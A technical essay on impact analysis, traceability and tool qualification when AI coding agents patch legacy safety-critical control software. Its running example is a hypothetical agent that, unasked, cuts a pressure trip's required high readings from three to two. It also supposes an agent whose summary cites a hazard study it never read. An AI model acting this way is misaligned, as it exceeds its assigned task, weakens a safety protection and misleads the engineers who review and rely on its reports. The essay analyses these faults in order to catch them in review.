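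If the tests are automatic and run overnight, repeating all of them takes less effort than arguing about which ones matter. Selecting tests carefully is worthwhile when a test needs an aircraft in flight or a plant shutdown. But repeating every test doesn't replace analyzing what the patch can affect, because the existing tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to check.

### The requirements in the three standards

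Clause 7.8 of IEC 61508-3 covers software modification, and the 2025 voting draft of the next edition keeps it. The impact analysis must establish whether the change requires a new hazard and risk analysis. An annex to the current edition grades the techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). In the table below, R means recommended and HR means highly recommended. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should justify the omission during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

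| Technique for a modification | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Verify changed modules again | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Verify affected modules again | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Validate the complete system again | – | R | HR | HR |
| Regression validation | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Configuration management | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Data recording and analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
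| Trace links to and from the safety requirements | R | R | HR | HR |

Regression validation is an alternative to complete revalidation, so the plant can repeat a chosen set of tests on the SIL 2 pressure trip instead of validating the whole system again. The safety of the patch then depends heavily on the analysis used to choose those tests.

Under section 12.1.1 of DO-178C, the developer reviews the safety assessment, analyses the effect of changed requirements and architecture, and determines which area the change affects. The standard suggests data flow, control flow, timing and traceability analysis for this. The developer must then reverify everything in the affected area, which may include much more than the modified lines.

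The FAA's advice on this subject has become shorter. Chapter 11 of the 2003 order listed ten analyses, including those of memory, input and output, development tools and the barriers between programs on one computer. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), known as Order 8110.49A, replaced that order and dropped the chapter. About a page of advice remains in the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which the agency offers as complementary information, not guidance. Under that advice, the developer identifies the baseline, lists the problem reports and new functions, and describes the impact of any change in areas such as tools, hardware, interfaces and code. Developers can still use the ten old analyses as a checklist, which would be sensible for an unfamiliar legacy program.

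IEC 62304 splits impact analysis across its clauses on maintenance, risk management and change control. The manufacturer analyses each change request for its effect on released products and the systems they connect to, and repeats any verification that the change has invalidated. For software in classes B and C, it must also check whether the change could interfere with existing risk controls. For example, if a pump's software stops the motor when pressure rises, a patch to the display code could delay the stop even if the code that controls the stop is unchanged.

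All three standards require the analysis for a one-line edit. The grade of the software mainly determines how much verification follows.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary note from the French accident investigation agency (BEA), reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

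The investigators turned to the elevator-aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The BEA thought the drop had probably happened during a switchover between them. On 28 November, Airbus reported in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions for the same hardware did not have the problem. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

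EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the remedy compulsory the same day, requiring airlines to replace or modify the computers before the next flight after 29 November. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The required version was L103+, the predecessor of L104. On most newer aircraft, mechanics could load it in a few hours, which ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) described as essentially reversing a recent update. Press reports also mentioned a hardware fix for older aircraft. Where units could not accept new software on board, Airbus told airlines to replace them with computers that already ran L103+, so those aircraft also went back to the earlier version.

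By 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but the agency estimated that only about 550 might need the work. The danger depended on the aircraft as well as the computer. Older A320s were on Airbus's list only if they had upturned wingtips called sharklets or a function that reduces the load on the wings. An impact analysis limited to the ELAC's own code therefore could not have determined how serious a fault in that code would be.

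The cause of the JetBlue incident is less certain than many headlines suggested. Airbus made the link to solar flares. EASA's emergency directive does not mention the sun and calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". EASA kept that wording in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July. The NTSB record also describes a concern with the software's design as a possible factor, and lists the investigation as ongoing. Hepher's *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* (2025) reports that Thales, which makes the computer, said the function in question ran on software that Thales was not responsible for.

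Airbus's alert does not identify which part of L104 created the weakness, so outsiders can't tell whether the impact analysis missed it or engineers considered it and judged it harmless. There is no sign that AI wrote any of the code. Radiation can flip single bits in a computer's memory, and flight software often includes checks that catch the corrupted values. If a change weakens such a check, every ordinary regression test may still pass, because the memory in the laboratory is intact. Engineers would find the fault only if their analysis led them to test the software with deliberately corrupted data.

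The case also supports keeping the last approved version ready to load. Airbus could act within a day because L103+ already existed with its approval, part numbers and loading instructions. The owner of a twenty-year-old controller may have no such copy. A rollback is also a change, so it needs its own analysis. Airbus had to revise its flight operations documents, and EASA later ordered amendments to the flight manual. A rollback also brings back any faults the newer version had fixed. If the chemical plant went back to its old timer code, the overflow and the need for regular restarts would return.

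### One changed line and thousands of changed bytes

The analysis so far has followed the source code, but the controller runs machine code compiled from it. If the new comparison in the timer patch takes four more bytes than the old one, everything stored after it moves by four bytes. The compiler and linker then have to recalculate the distances and addresses in instructions that jump across that point or refer to data beyond it. The compiler may also rearrange nearby code, and some build systems insert the date and time. As a result, the old and new executables can differ in thousands of bytes even though most of the program behaves as before.

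This makes it hard to show that nothing else has changed. An engineer comparing the files cannot easily tell a shifted address from a changed calculation. If the original compiler is gone, a newer one may translate every function differently, and the company can no longer confine the impact to the edited line. It is worth rebuilding the unmodified source first and comparing the result with the program in the field. If they differ, the company should fix its baseline before anyone looks at the patch.

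One way to limit what a patch affects is to change the executable directly. Awadhutkar, Tamrawi and Sauceda (2026) tried this in a preliminary experiment, published by the engineering society SAE as *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems*. Their method calculates how a source change affects the machine code and rewrites only the affected bytes. One source change altered thousands of bytes after recompiling, but only a few with their method. They argue that such patches save bandwidth, simplify regression testing and disturb less of the certified software.

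The result is promising for old equipment, especially where nobody can run the original compiler. But one source change is limited evidence for claims about aircraft and cars in general, and a patch that changes only a few bytes can still change behaviour substantially. On many ARM processors, the requested repair to the timer test could change just one byte, because the old and new tests can use the same compare instruction and differ only in the condition on the branch that follows. The unrequested edit, which cuts the number of high readings from three to two, would typically also change one byte, so counting changed bytes would not distinguish it from the repair.

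A direct patch also makes the executable differ from what the compiler would produce from the source. The developer has to show separately that the patched executable corresponds to the source, and the next ordinary rebuild will bring back all the shifted addresses. A proof that the old and new programs behave identically outside the intended change would be stronger evidence than a short list of changed bytes.

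### The analysis for the timer patch

Suppose the plant's engineer finds the timer comparison in a small function that four parts of the program share. The FAA lists counter and timer wrap-around among the foreseeable errors that developers should handle in the design, so a shared function is a sensible place for the repair. A repair there affects all four callers.

| Caller | Delay | When the program checks the deadline | After the repair |
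|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure trip | 500 milliseconds | Until the delay ends | Correct |
| Lost-sensor alarm | 2 seconds | Until the next message or the alarm | Correct |
| Shutdown-valve test | 30 days, set once at start-up | Until the test begins | Test begins at start-up |
| Start-up bypass | 2 minutes, set once at start-up | For as long as the controller runs | Bypass returns after about 24.8 days |

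The valve test's 30-day delay exceeds the new comparison's 24.8-day limit. When the controller starts at zero, subtracting the deadline of 2,592,000,000 milliseconds gives 1,702,967,296 in 32 bits. Because this result is positive, the program treats the 30 days as over and would move the shutdown valve while operators were still bringing the vessel up to pressure. The old comparison handled this delay correctly because the deadline did not wrap.

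The start-up bypass is more dangerous and easier to miss. Pressure readings fluctuate while the pumps start, so the program sets a two-minute deadline and ignores the readings until then. It never clears this deadline and keeps checking whether it has passed. With the new comparison, a deadline more than about 24.8 days in the past is treated as being in the future, so the controller would go back to ignoring high pressure for another 24.8 days.

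With the old code, the bypass came back for two minutes every 49.7 days, about 1/36,000 of the running time. After the repair, it would be active half the time in a controller that ran without restarts, so the trip would fail on about half of all demands, far outside its SIL 2 target. An engineer who checked only the longest delay in use would have approved the bypass, because two minutes is far below the limit on delays. The analysis also has to cover how long the program keeps using each deadline.

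Each caller is simple to fix. The program can record that the bypass has ended and then stop checking its deadline, and it can count the 30 days separately. The modification request has to cover these two further edits. Alternatively, the engineer could leave the shared function alone and use the new comparison only in the pressure trip. This would affect less of the program but leave the overflow in the other callers, which is defensible only if the plant keeps restarting the controller before the counter wraps.

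Execution time is a minor concern here. Suppose each cycle of the program must finish within 10 milliseconds and takes at most 8.8. A few extra instructions per caller might add some microseconds, which would barely reduce the 12% margin. The engineer should still measure the longest cycle on the real controller, because the new code may have caused the compiler to arrange other parts of the program differently. The comparison needs no extra stored data.

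The last item is the trip function, where the agent cut the number of consecutive high readings needed for a trip from three to two. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of being falsely high, the probability of three false readings in a row would be one in a million, and of two in a row, one in 10,000. Real sensor noise often comes in bursts, so the true ratio could be quite different. The engineer would also have to check whether the same constant is used elsewhere, for instance to decide when a sensor has failed. None of this work is necessary if the number is restored to three.

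The analysis determines which tests to run. A tester can load the counter with a chosen value instead of waiting 50 days for it to overflow. One test starts the trip delay 300 milliseconds before the overflow, and another delays the check until after the overflow. A third moves the counter forward 25 days after start-up and confirms that high pressure still trips the plant. Others cover the start of the valve test and trips with two and three high readings. The plant's old test suite probably never ran for more than a few hours at a time, so the agent's patch could pass all of it despite containing the bypass fault.

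### What an AI can contribute

Ordinary analysis tools list callers and trace variables by fixed rules. A language model can find connections those rules do not cover. For example, it can link a 30-day valve test mentioned in a maintenance manual to a constant in the code, and flag that the new comparison might break the valve test. It can also detect that a deadline stays in use long after it has passed, and draft a software test that advances the counter. This could save days of reading for a legacy program that nobody on the staff knows well.

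Good public measurements of how reliably models find what a patch can affect in safety-critical code are scarce, so a company would have to make its own. It could take past changes whose effects it now knows, give the model only the material that engineers had at the time, and measure what share of the affected parts the model finds. That share matters more than the number of false alarms. A model that finds each affected part with 95% probability, independently of the others, would find all the parts affected by a 20-part change only about 36% of the time.

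A false alarm takes perhaps an hour of an engineer's time. A missed dependency can have far worse consequences, depending on whether the company finds it before an accident and has something safe to go back to. For the A320, the FAA estimated labour at $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 for the 550 in the United States. That excludes parts, for which the FAA had no figures, and doesn't cover cancelled flights or the injuries to 22 people. In the chemical plant, the first sign of the missed bypass could be a vessel bursting because the controller wasn't responding to its pressure.

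This difference in consequences suggests a rule. The model may add items to the list of affected parts for an engineer to check. It should not remove items that a conventional tool or a person has found, unless an engineer confirms the reason from the code or the records. For example, the model could wrongly dismiss the start-up bypass because two minutes is well below the limit, and that reason would sound convincing.

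## Tracing a patch to requirements when old records are incomplete

To judge what a patch affects, an engineer has to compare the code with some statement of what it should do. Traceability makes this possible by recording two-way links between requirements and code. The engineer can find missing code and tests by following the links forward from a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The engineer can also trace a line of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there, which exposes behaviour that nobody requested, such as the new trip count in the timer patch.

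### The chain in each standard

DO-178C has the longest chain of trace links. System requirements describe what the equipment must do in the aircraft. The developer turns them into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from, and finally source code. Requirements also link to test cases, test procedures and results. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, explains that DO-178B already included two-way links, but obscurely. DO-178C states them explicitly and makes the trace data a separate record.

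According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, Level D software needs trace links only to the high-level requirements, while Levels A to C need links down to the source code. Level A also needs a link from the source code to the executable. Many compilers insert branches that the source doesn't contain, and the developer has to identify and test them.

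IEC 62304 focuses on risk and requires the manufacturer to link system requirements, software requirements, system tests and the software's risk controls. The manufacturer must also trace each hazardous situation to its software cause, the control that prevents it and the verification of that control. The standard doesn't explicitly require a link to every line of code. IEC 61508 covers traceability from safety needs through software requirements and design to tests, but it only recommends these links at SIL 2, the level of the plant's pressure trip. An assessor may therefore accept gaps in the plant's records that an aviation authority would not.

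A derived requirement arises during development, often because of a design choice, and does not follow directly from a higher-level requirement. Under DO-178C, the developer must record the reason for each derived high-level requirement and pass the requirement to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, who could not have considered it when they first analysed the hazards.

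### A trace table for the timer patch

Suppose the plant still has the software specification page that sets the 500-millisecond trip delay, and a maintenance manual that describes the valve test. The impact analysis added two edits to the agent's patch, one for the valve test and one for the start-up bypass. The engineer can now trace every change.

| Changed code | Requirement | Source of the requirement | Test |
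|---|---|---|---|
| New time comparison | The trip delay lasts 500 milliseconds | Surviving specification | Start a delay 300 milliseconds before the counter overflows |
| New time comparison | No delay exceeds 2³¹ milliseconds (about 24.8 days), and no deadline stays in use for that long after it has passed | Derived from the new comparison | Review every delay and deadline in the program |
| Separate count for the valve test | The valve test begins 30 days after start-up | Maintenance manual | Confirm that the valve stays still at start-up and moves after 30 days |
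| Record that the bypass has ended | The controller ignores pressure only in the first two minutes | Recovered from the code, for a process engineer to confirm | Move the counter forward 25 days and apply high pressure |
| Trip count cut from three to two | None | None | None |

Nobody at the plant asked for the limit in the second row, but the new comparison is unsafe without it. The engineer has to record the limit and the reason for it, and send both to whoever maintains the hazard analysis. Otherwise, a programmer who adds a 40-day delay five years from now will have no warning about the limit.

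The last row has no requirement. According to Electronic Design, when code doesn't trace to a requirement, either someone failed to record the link or the code is extraneous. DO-178C generally expects developers to remove extraneous code. They often find it by checking which code the requirements-based tests never run, but this would miss the altered count because the same line runs whether the number is two or three. Someone has to check which requirement each changed line serves.

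The original count of three doesn't trace to a requirement either, because the document that might explain it is missing. But the plant accepted the controller with a count of three and has run it that way for years, while a count of two has no operating history and nobody requested it. Restoring three returns the controller to a known state and leaves one old gap in the records to fill. If the plant prefers two, it can raise a separate modification request, study the hazards, write the requirement and test the change.

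### Whether an AI author breaks the chain

*AI-Generated Code Risks*, an article by Jama Software, which sells requirements management tools, argues that AI-generated code leaves gaps in the chain of evidence. When a model implements a feature, it sets dozens of details, such as timeouts and error handling, that no requirement covers. Each is in effect a derived requirement, but the model doesn't record any of them. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI-generated code typically lacks explicit trace links, and that agents' descriptions of their changes don't always match the code.

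This argument conflates two kinds of record. The link between code and a requirement depends only on what each contains, so anyone who understands both can establish it later. *TraceLLM* (2026) accordingly defines trace creation as establishing links during or after development. But the code's history, including who or what wrote it, from which instructions and why, may be lost permanently if nobody records it at the time.

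The standards strictly require a link between a patch and its requirements, but they require much less history. The passage of DO-178B that comes closest to requiring a history calls for evidence that the outputs of each process "can be traced to their activity and inputs" (quoted in Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016, *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, an FAA-sponsored study). IEC 61508 requires the modification request, the impact analysis and the version history. IEC 62304 requires a trail connecting the problem report, the change request and the approval.

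A company can provide all of this for an AI-written patch. The inputs are the fault report and an identified version of the source code, and the activity is an edit that a named engineer reviewed and accepted. None of the three standards requires a full record of the author's reasoning. Human programmers often don't record their full reasoning either, as the unexplained three shows.

AI authorship therefore doesn't by itself break traceability, but Jama Software is right about the number of unrecorded decisions. A programmer who wrote a repair last week can usually say why a constant changed. With an agent's patch, the reviewer has to find each unrecorded decision in the code and either write a requirement for it or remove it. This takes minutes for a ten-line patch, but for 10,000 lines it could easily take longer than writing the code by hand.

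Recording links while the code is being written would reduce this work. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all methods for recovering links work retrospectively, and proposes building traceability into the code itself. A company could also instruct its agent to cite a requirement for every edit. The reviewer would still have to check the citations, because an agent could easily link the altered count to the wrong requirement, such as the one for the 500-millisecond delay, which concerns the same trip.

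### Model versions, prompts and logs

Companies keep configuration records of the exact version of everything that went into a product so that they can rebuild it. The compiler belongs in these records because a different version may produce a different executable. DO-178C has quality staff confirm that they can regenerate the executable from the archived source code. If the company has archived the code that the model wrote, it can rebuild the product without running the model again.

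Repeating the model's run is often impossible because providers retire old models, and the same prompt can produce different code even with the randomness setting at zero. A company that archived only its prompts and had a model regenerate the code for every build could not be sure of getting the program it had tested.

The company still has good reasons to log the model's exact version, the prompt, the agent's settings and the files it opened. If a particular model is found to weaken safety limits, the company can find every patch that model wrote. The log can also help a reviewer check the agent's explanations. If the agent's summary cites the hazard study in support of two readings, but the log shows that the agent never opened the study, the reviewer can reject the explanation without researching it further.

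Small differences in a prompt can greatly affect how many trace links a model finds. Banerjee and colleagues tried two prompts that differed mainly in an instruction to prefer false alarms to missed links. The model found 80.9% of the true links on average with this instruction and 50.4% without it. A reader could not explain this difference from a record that gave only the model's name.

### Old software without requirements

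Section 12.1.4 of DO-178C, on upgrading a development baseline, covers inadequate records. The FAA lists this section as unchanged from DO-178B. The developer keeps the old data that still meets the objectives, identifies what needs upgrading and describes the strategy in a plan for the authority. Where data is missing or inadequate, the developer may use reverse engineering, which the standard defines as "developing higher level software data from existing software data" (quoted in Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*). In practice, this usually means working out requirements from the code.

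Reverse engineering is common in aviation. Romanski and colleagues surveyed 162 people who develop or approve airborne software, and 40% had worked on at least one project that used it. Developers reported that authorities initially rejected fewer than 5% of such projects, but 18% of the respondents who approve software said they reject any project that contains reverse engineering.

Official advice is scarce. The authorities' best-known paper on the subject, CAST-18, came from an international group that has been inactive since October 2016. The FAA says on its *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page that the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance, and it has removed its links to them. Romanski and colleagues recommend disclosing reverse engineering in the plan, since an authority that discovers it later may withhold approval.

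The main difficulty with writing requirements from existing code is that the code can contain faults. Normally, a programmer writes code from a requirement, and a reviewer checks the code against it, assuming the requirement is correct. If an engineer has written the requirement from the code, a match shows only that the engineer described the code faithfully. The code may still do the wrong thing or lack something the plant needs. Romanski and colleagues therefore consider subject matter experts critical, including both people who know how the equipment should behave and people who know the code.

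The timer is an example of how a fault can become a requirement. An engineer might recover this requirement from the old code: "The delay shall end when the clock value is greater than or equal to the deadline value." This reproduces the code's overflow fault, so the faulty program would pass tests based on it and the repaired program would fail them. A better requirement would be: "The trip delay shall last 500 milliseconds, however long the controller has been running." To write this, the engineer has to ask what the delay is for. Romanski and colleagues would forbid recovered requirements that merely restate the code, because tests based on them exercise the implementation without checking the expected behaviour.

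They also recommend placing the code under version control before anyone writes requirements from it. For the timer patch, that means recovering the requirements from the old program. If the engineer used the patched version, "two high readings" could enter the specification, and the agent's unrequested edit would then trace to a requirement.

Reverse engineering can also uncover faults. Romanski's company, Verocel, examined 13 of its own approved projects, which contained about 250,000 lines of code, nearly all at Levels A and B. Of 2,064 serious problem reports, engineers wrote 54% while deriving requirements or similar records from more detailed material. Verocel sells this service and had no comparison group, so the figures don't show that reverse engineering works better than ordinary development. Still, they suggest that much of the benefit comes from making someone understand the code.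 A plant that had an AI write the missing requirements and merely filed them would get the documents but could lose much of that benefit.

If the old tests are missing too, the engineer can write new ones from the recovered requirements and run them on the unpatched program first. A failure means that either the recovered requirement is wrong or the old program has a fault, and it is useful to know this before the patch adds another possible cause.

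Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* and its EASA counterpart, missing build tools can force a developer to upgrade its processes to DO-178C. The FAA expects an analysis to support any claim that the development environment has not changed significantly, and replacing a lost compiler could well count as a significant change. Adding a coding agent, which the FAA's circular doesn't mention, could also count as one. A developer that wants to use an agent on a DO-178B program would be wise to settle this question with the authority before starting.

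### How well AI recovers links and requirements

Researchers measure the recovery of trace links by precision, the share of suggested links that are correct, and recall, the share of true links that are found. Recall usually matters more for safety work, because an engineer can reject a false link but may never learn about a missing one.

Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model from August 2025, the requirements and Java code of three systems for which people had already recorded the correct links between requirements and code. They compared three methods. In the first, a search program picked the 20 code files most similar in wording to each requirement, and the model judged each file. In the second, the model read all the code at once. In the third, one copy of the model argued for links, another argued against them, and a third decided. One of the systems, Dronology, is aerospace software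 and the closest of the three to a control program.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Dronology precision | Dronology recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then judge | 43.6% | 42.3% | 46.1% | 24.1% |
| Read all the code | 17.8% | 80.9% | 18.3% | 69.7% |
| Debate | 24.5% | 71.0% | 26.3% | 50.4% |

The search method does badly when the code and the requirement use different words, because the model never sees the files that the search leaves out. On Dronology, the model that read all the code suggested 1,499 links, of which 274 were correct, and missed 119 other correct links. An engineer would still have far fewer pairs to check than the 10,488 possible pairs of requirement and file. But with three in ten true links missing, the result could serve only as a first draft of a trace table.

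*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) tested earlier models on linking documentation to code and found high precision but recall of only 47% to 75%. Some wrong links were "phantom" links to code that the documentation mentioned but the researchers had not supplied. A legacy project could easily have this problem, since its surviving manuals may describe deleted modules. A simple script can catch such links by checking that every linked item exists.

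These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better. Banerjee and colleagues could calculate recall only because someone had recorded the true links. To calculate it for its own system, a plant that has lost its records would have to identify a small set of true links by hand, in a part of the program that its engineers know well.

Writing missing requirements is harder than linking existing ones. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) notes that earlier methods for recovering requirements from code do not reconstruct a whole program's specification. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini write requirements for two applications of about 24,000 and 28,000 lines. Human evaluators checked whether the code implemented each requirement, but not whether anyone had intended the behaviour. Of the requirements meant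 to be high quality, 24.5% had defects such as vague wording.

Korn and colleagues also asked the model for requirements that the code did not implement, as a control group. Human evaluators judged that the code did implement 73.8% of those without wording defects. This is discouraging for legacy safety software, where the most valuable requirement to recover may be one that the code fails to meet, such as a requirement that a delay still work when the counter overflows.

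Other researchers disagree about whether a model copies a program's faults into its specification. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a repair method in which a model first writes a specification from buggy code, and this first version "inherits the defect". Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 50 C programs. They report that it could almost always spot the bugs and specify the intended behaviour, even without any context.

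The results may differ partly because some programs were more familiar than others. Granberry and colleagues used many textbook exercises, such as binary search, whose purpose a model can recognise from its training data. Clock overflow is also a well-known fault, so a good model might write the correct delay requirement from the old code. But it can't work out from general knowledge whether this vessel needs two high readings or three. The plant could reasonably have a model draft requirements for common routines, but should get limits and counts from its own documents, measurements and process engineers.

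### Proven in use

Some old programs lack good requirements and tests but have run for many years without trouble. IEC 61508 lets a developer use this operating record as evidence that the software is "proven in use", and DO-178C has a similar provision for "product service history". A 2011 handbook from ECSS, the European space standards body, lists service history and reverse engineering among the techniques for qualifying reused software.

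If dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a company needs to have run the software without a dangerous failure for long enough that this probability is only 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ.

To show a failure rate below one in a million hours, the company therefore needs about three million hours without a failure. One controller would take 342 years to run that long, and 100 controllers would take 3.4 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The plant's pressure trip acts only in emergencies, so its operators would count demands instead of hours. They would need about 300 successful trips in a row to show a failure probability below one in 100, the weakest SIL 2 performance. A probability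 below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000.

The formula assumes that the software and its conditions of use stay the same and that users report every failure. Under DO-178C, credit for service history likewise depends on whether the record is relevant and sufficient, and on what problems occurred. The FAA recommends involving technical specialists in such cases. The third edition of IEC 61508 will revise its annex on proven in use, with what IEC describes as new wording, explanations and examples.

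Software faults depend on conditions, so a long operating record is weak evidence about conditions that never arose. For example, if 100 plants restart their controllers every month, the controllers can run for a combined three million hours without a timer failure, because the counter never reaches its limit at 49.7 days. A plant that skipped two restarts would still hit the overflow.

After a patch, operating hours on the old version don't automatically count for the new one. The hardware keeps its record, and software modules can keep theirs if the impact analysis shows that the patch doesn't affect them and their compiled code is unchanged. The shared timer function has to start again from zero, and the four parts of the program that use it lose much of their record too. Rebuilding with a newer compiler weakens every module's record.

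Even a small chance that the patch introduced a dangerous fault can outweigh a long record of trouble-free operation. Suppose engineers put that chance at 1% and expect such a fault to cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average. The patch then adds an expected one failure per million hours, the same rate that three million trouble-free hours were meant to rule out.

Frequent patching makes the problem worse. If the company used coding agents to ship a new version every month, its 100 controllers would run each version for only about 73,000 hours in total. Even with no failures, the company could only show that the failure rate is below roughly one in 24,000 hours, about 40 times the target of one in a million.

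## Whether the AI counts as a tool that must be qualified

A new patch has no operating record, so a company can trust it only by checking it or by qualifying the tool that wrote it. Whether a coding agent needs qualification depends largely on what the company does with the patch afterwards.

### The rule for aircraft software

Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires a developer to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes if nobody verifies the tool's output. The qualification must give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains how to apply these requirements.

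A developer need not qualify a tool that can put errors into the software if someone verifies its output independently of the tool. For a tool that can only overlook errors, someone must instead independently confirm the activity that the tool took over. Developers usually don't qualify compilers, because they test the compiled programs.

When a tool needs qualification, the developer determines its tool qualification level (TQL) from three criteria and the level of the software. LDRA, which sells test tools, reproduces the scheme in its briefing *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

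| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Automates a check, could miss an error, and its results justify cutting other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Could miss an error, but replaces only the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

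A program that checks source code against a coding standard meets criterion 3. An analysis tool meets criterion 2 if the developer uses its result to justify dropping a different protection. For example, the tool may find no possible division by zero, and the developer may therefore leave out the code that would have caught one in flight.

DO-330, the companion standard on tools, sets 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. At TQL-5, the developer treats the tool as a black box and needs no records of how its maker built it. At the other end of the scale, *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), a guide to the standard, compares the work of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the airborne software itself.

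Qualification covers one use of a tool on one airborne system. LDRA warns that a certificate from a body such as TÜV is irrelevant to qualification, although a vendor's package of documents and test cases can save the developer much of the work.

For software approved under DO-178 or DO-178A, the FAA tells developers to apply section 12.2 of DO-178C to any new tool. If the software was approved under DO-178B, they may keep their old tool process. A coding agent used to patch avionics software from the 1980s therefore has to meet the current rule on tools, even if the rest of the work follows the 1980s standard.

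### Tool classes in industry, cars and medical devices

IEC 61508 sorts off-line support tools into three classes by how they can affect the finished program. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a test harness or a static analyser, can miss a defect but cannot create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the executable code directly or indirectly.

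For T2 and T3 tools, the developer needs documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, and must assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For a T3 tool, the developer also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation. Without that evidence, it must have effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the safety system. Each new version must be qualified too, although evidence from an earlier version can count towards this.

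A coding agent that writes patches is a T3 tool. It does not belong in T1 with text editors, because it adds code that the engineer did not type. It is still T3 if the engineer retypes its suggestions, because the definition of T3 includes indirect contributions to the executable code.

Many standards derived from IEC 61508 require tool qualification without specifying exactly how to do it, according to LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety*. Annex H in the third edition of IEC 61508 should help. It is normative in the IEC's 2025 draft, meaning that anyone who claims conformity must follow it. It covers planning, user documentation and the classification of a tool "in the usage context". A company would presumably have to classify the same model separately for writing code and for writing tests.

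Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, two judgements determine a tool's confidence level (TCL). The developer first decides whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. The tool impact is TI2 if it could and TI1 if it could not. The developer then rates its confidence that the tool's errors would be prevented or detected as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or lower (TD3).

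| | TD1: high | TD2: medium | TD3: lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: cannot introduce or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: could introduce or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other two levels, the developer can qualify the tool using its record in earlier projects, an evaluation of how its maker developed it, validation tests, or proof that the maker followed a safety standard. The standard recommends different methods depending on the risk. The *Tool Verification Report Template* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, has developers evaluate each use of a tool separately and give the tool the level of its most demanding use.

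The medical rules have no comparable grades. For class B and C software, IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to keep tools that could affect the product under configuration control. ISO 13485, a quality management standard that the FDA's rules have incorporated since February 2026, requires them to validate the software they use in their quality system, with effort proportional to the risk.

### The argument from full verification

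Companies that want to use coding agents without qualifying them can argue as follows:

1. The ordinary process verifies the whole patch, just as it would verify a programmer's patch.
2. A tool needs qualification only if its output goes unverified.
3. The agent that wrote the patch therefore needs no qualification.

The claim about when a tool needs qualification is well supported in aviation. Section 12.2 supports it, and so does EASA's (2026) paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA accepts that AI tools "may not require qualification" if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Where a company relies on the output without such checks, EASA would require a level of qualification that matches the risk. The paper is not a rule, and "may not" leaves room for an authority to disagree in a particular case, but authorities have accepted the same reasoning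 for compilers for decades.

The claim is too strong for an industrial plant. Under IEC 61508, an agent remains a T3 tool even when engineers check every line it writes, so the plant still has to assess the tool and keep records about it. Verification makes these duties much easier. The plant is unlikely to find evidence that a language model conforms to its documentation, but it can present its own checks of the patch as the measures that control the model's faults.

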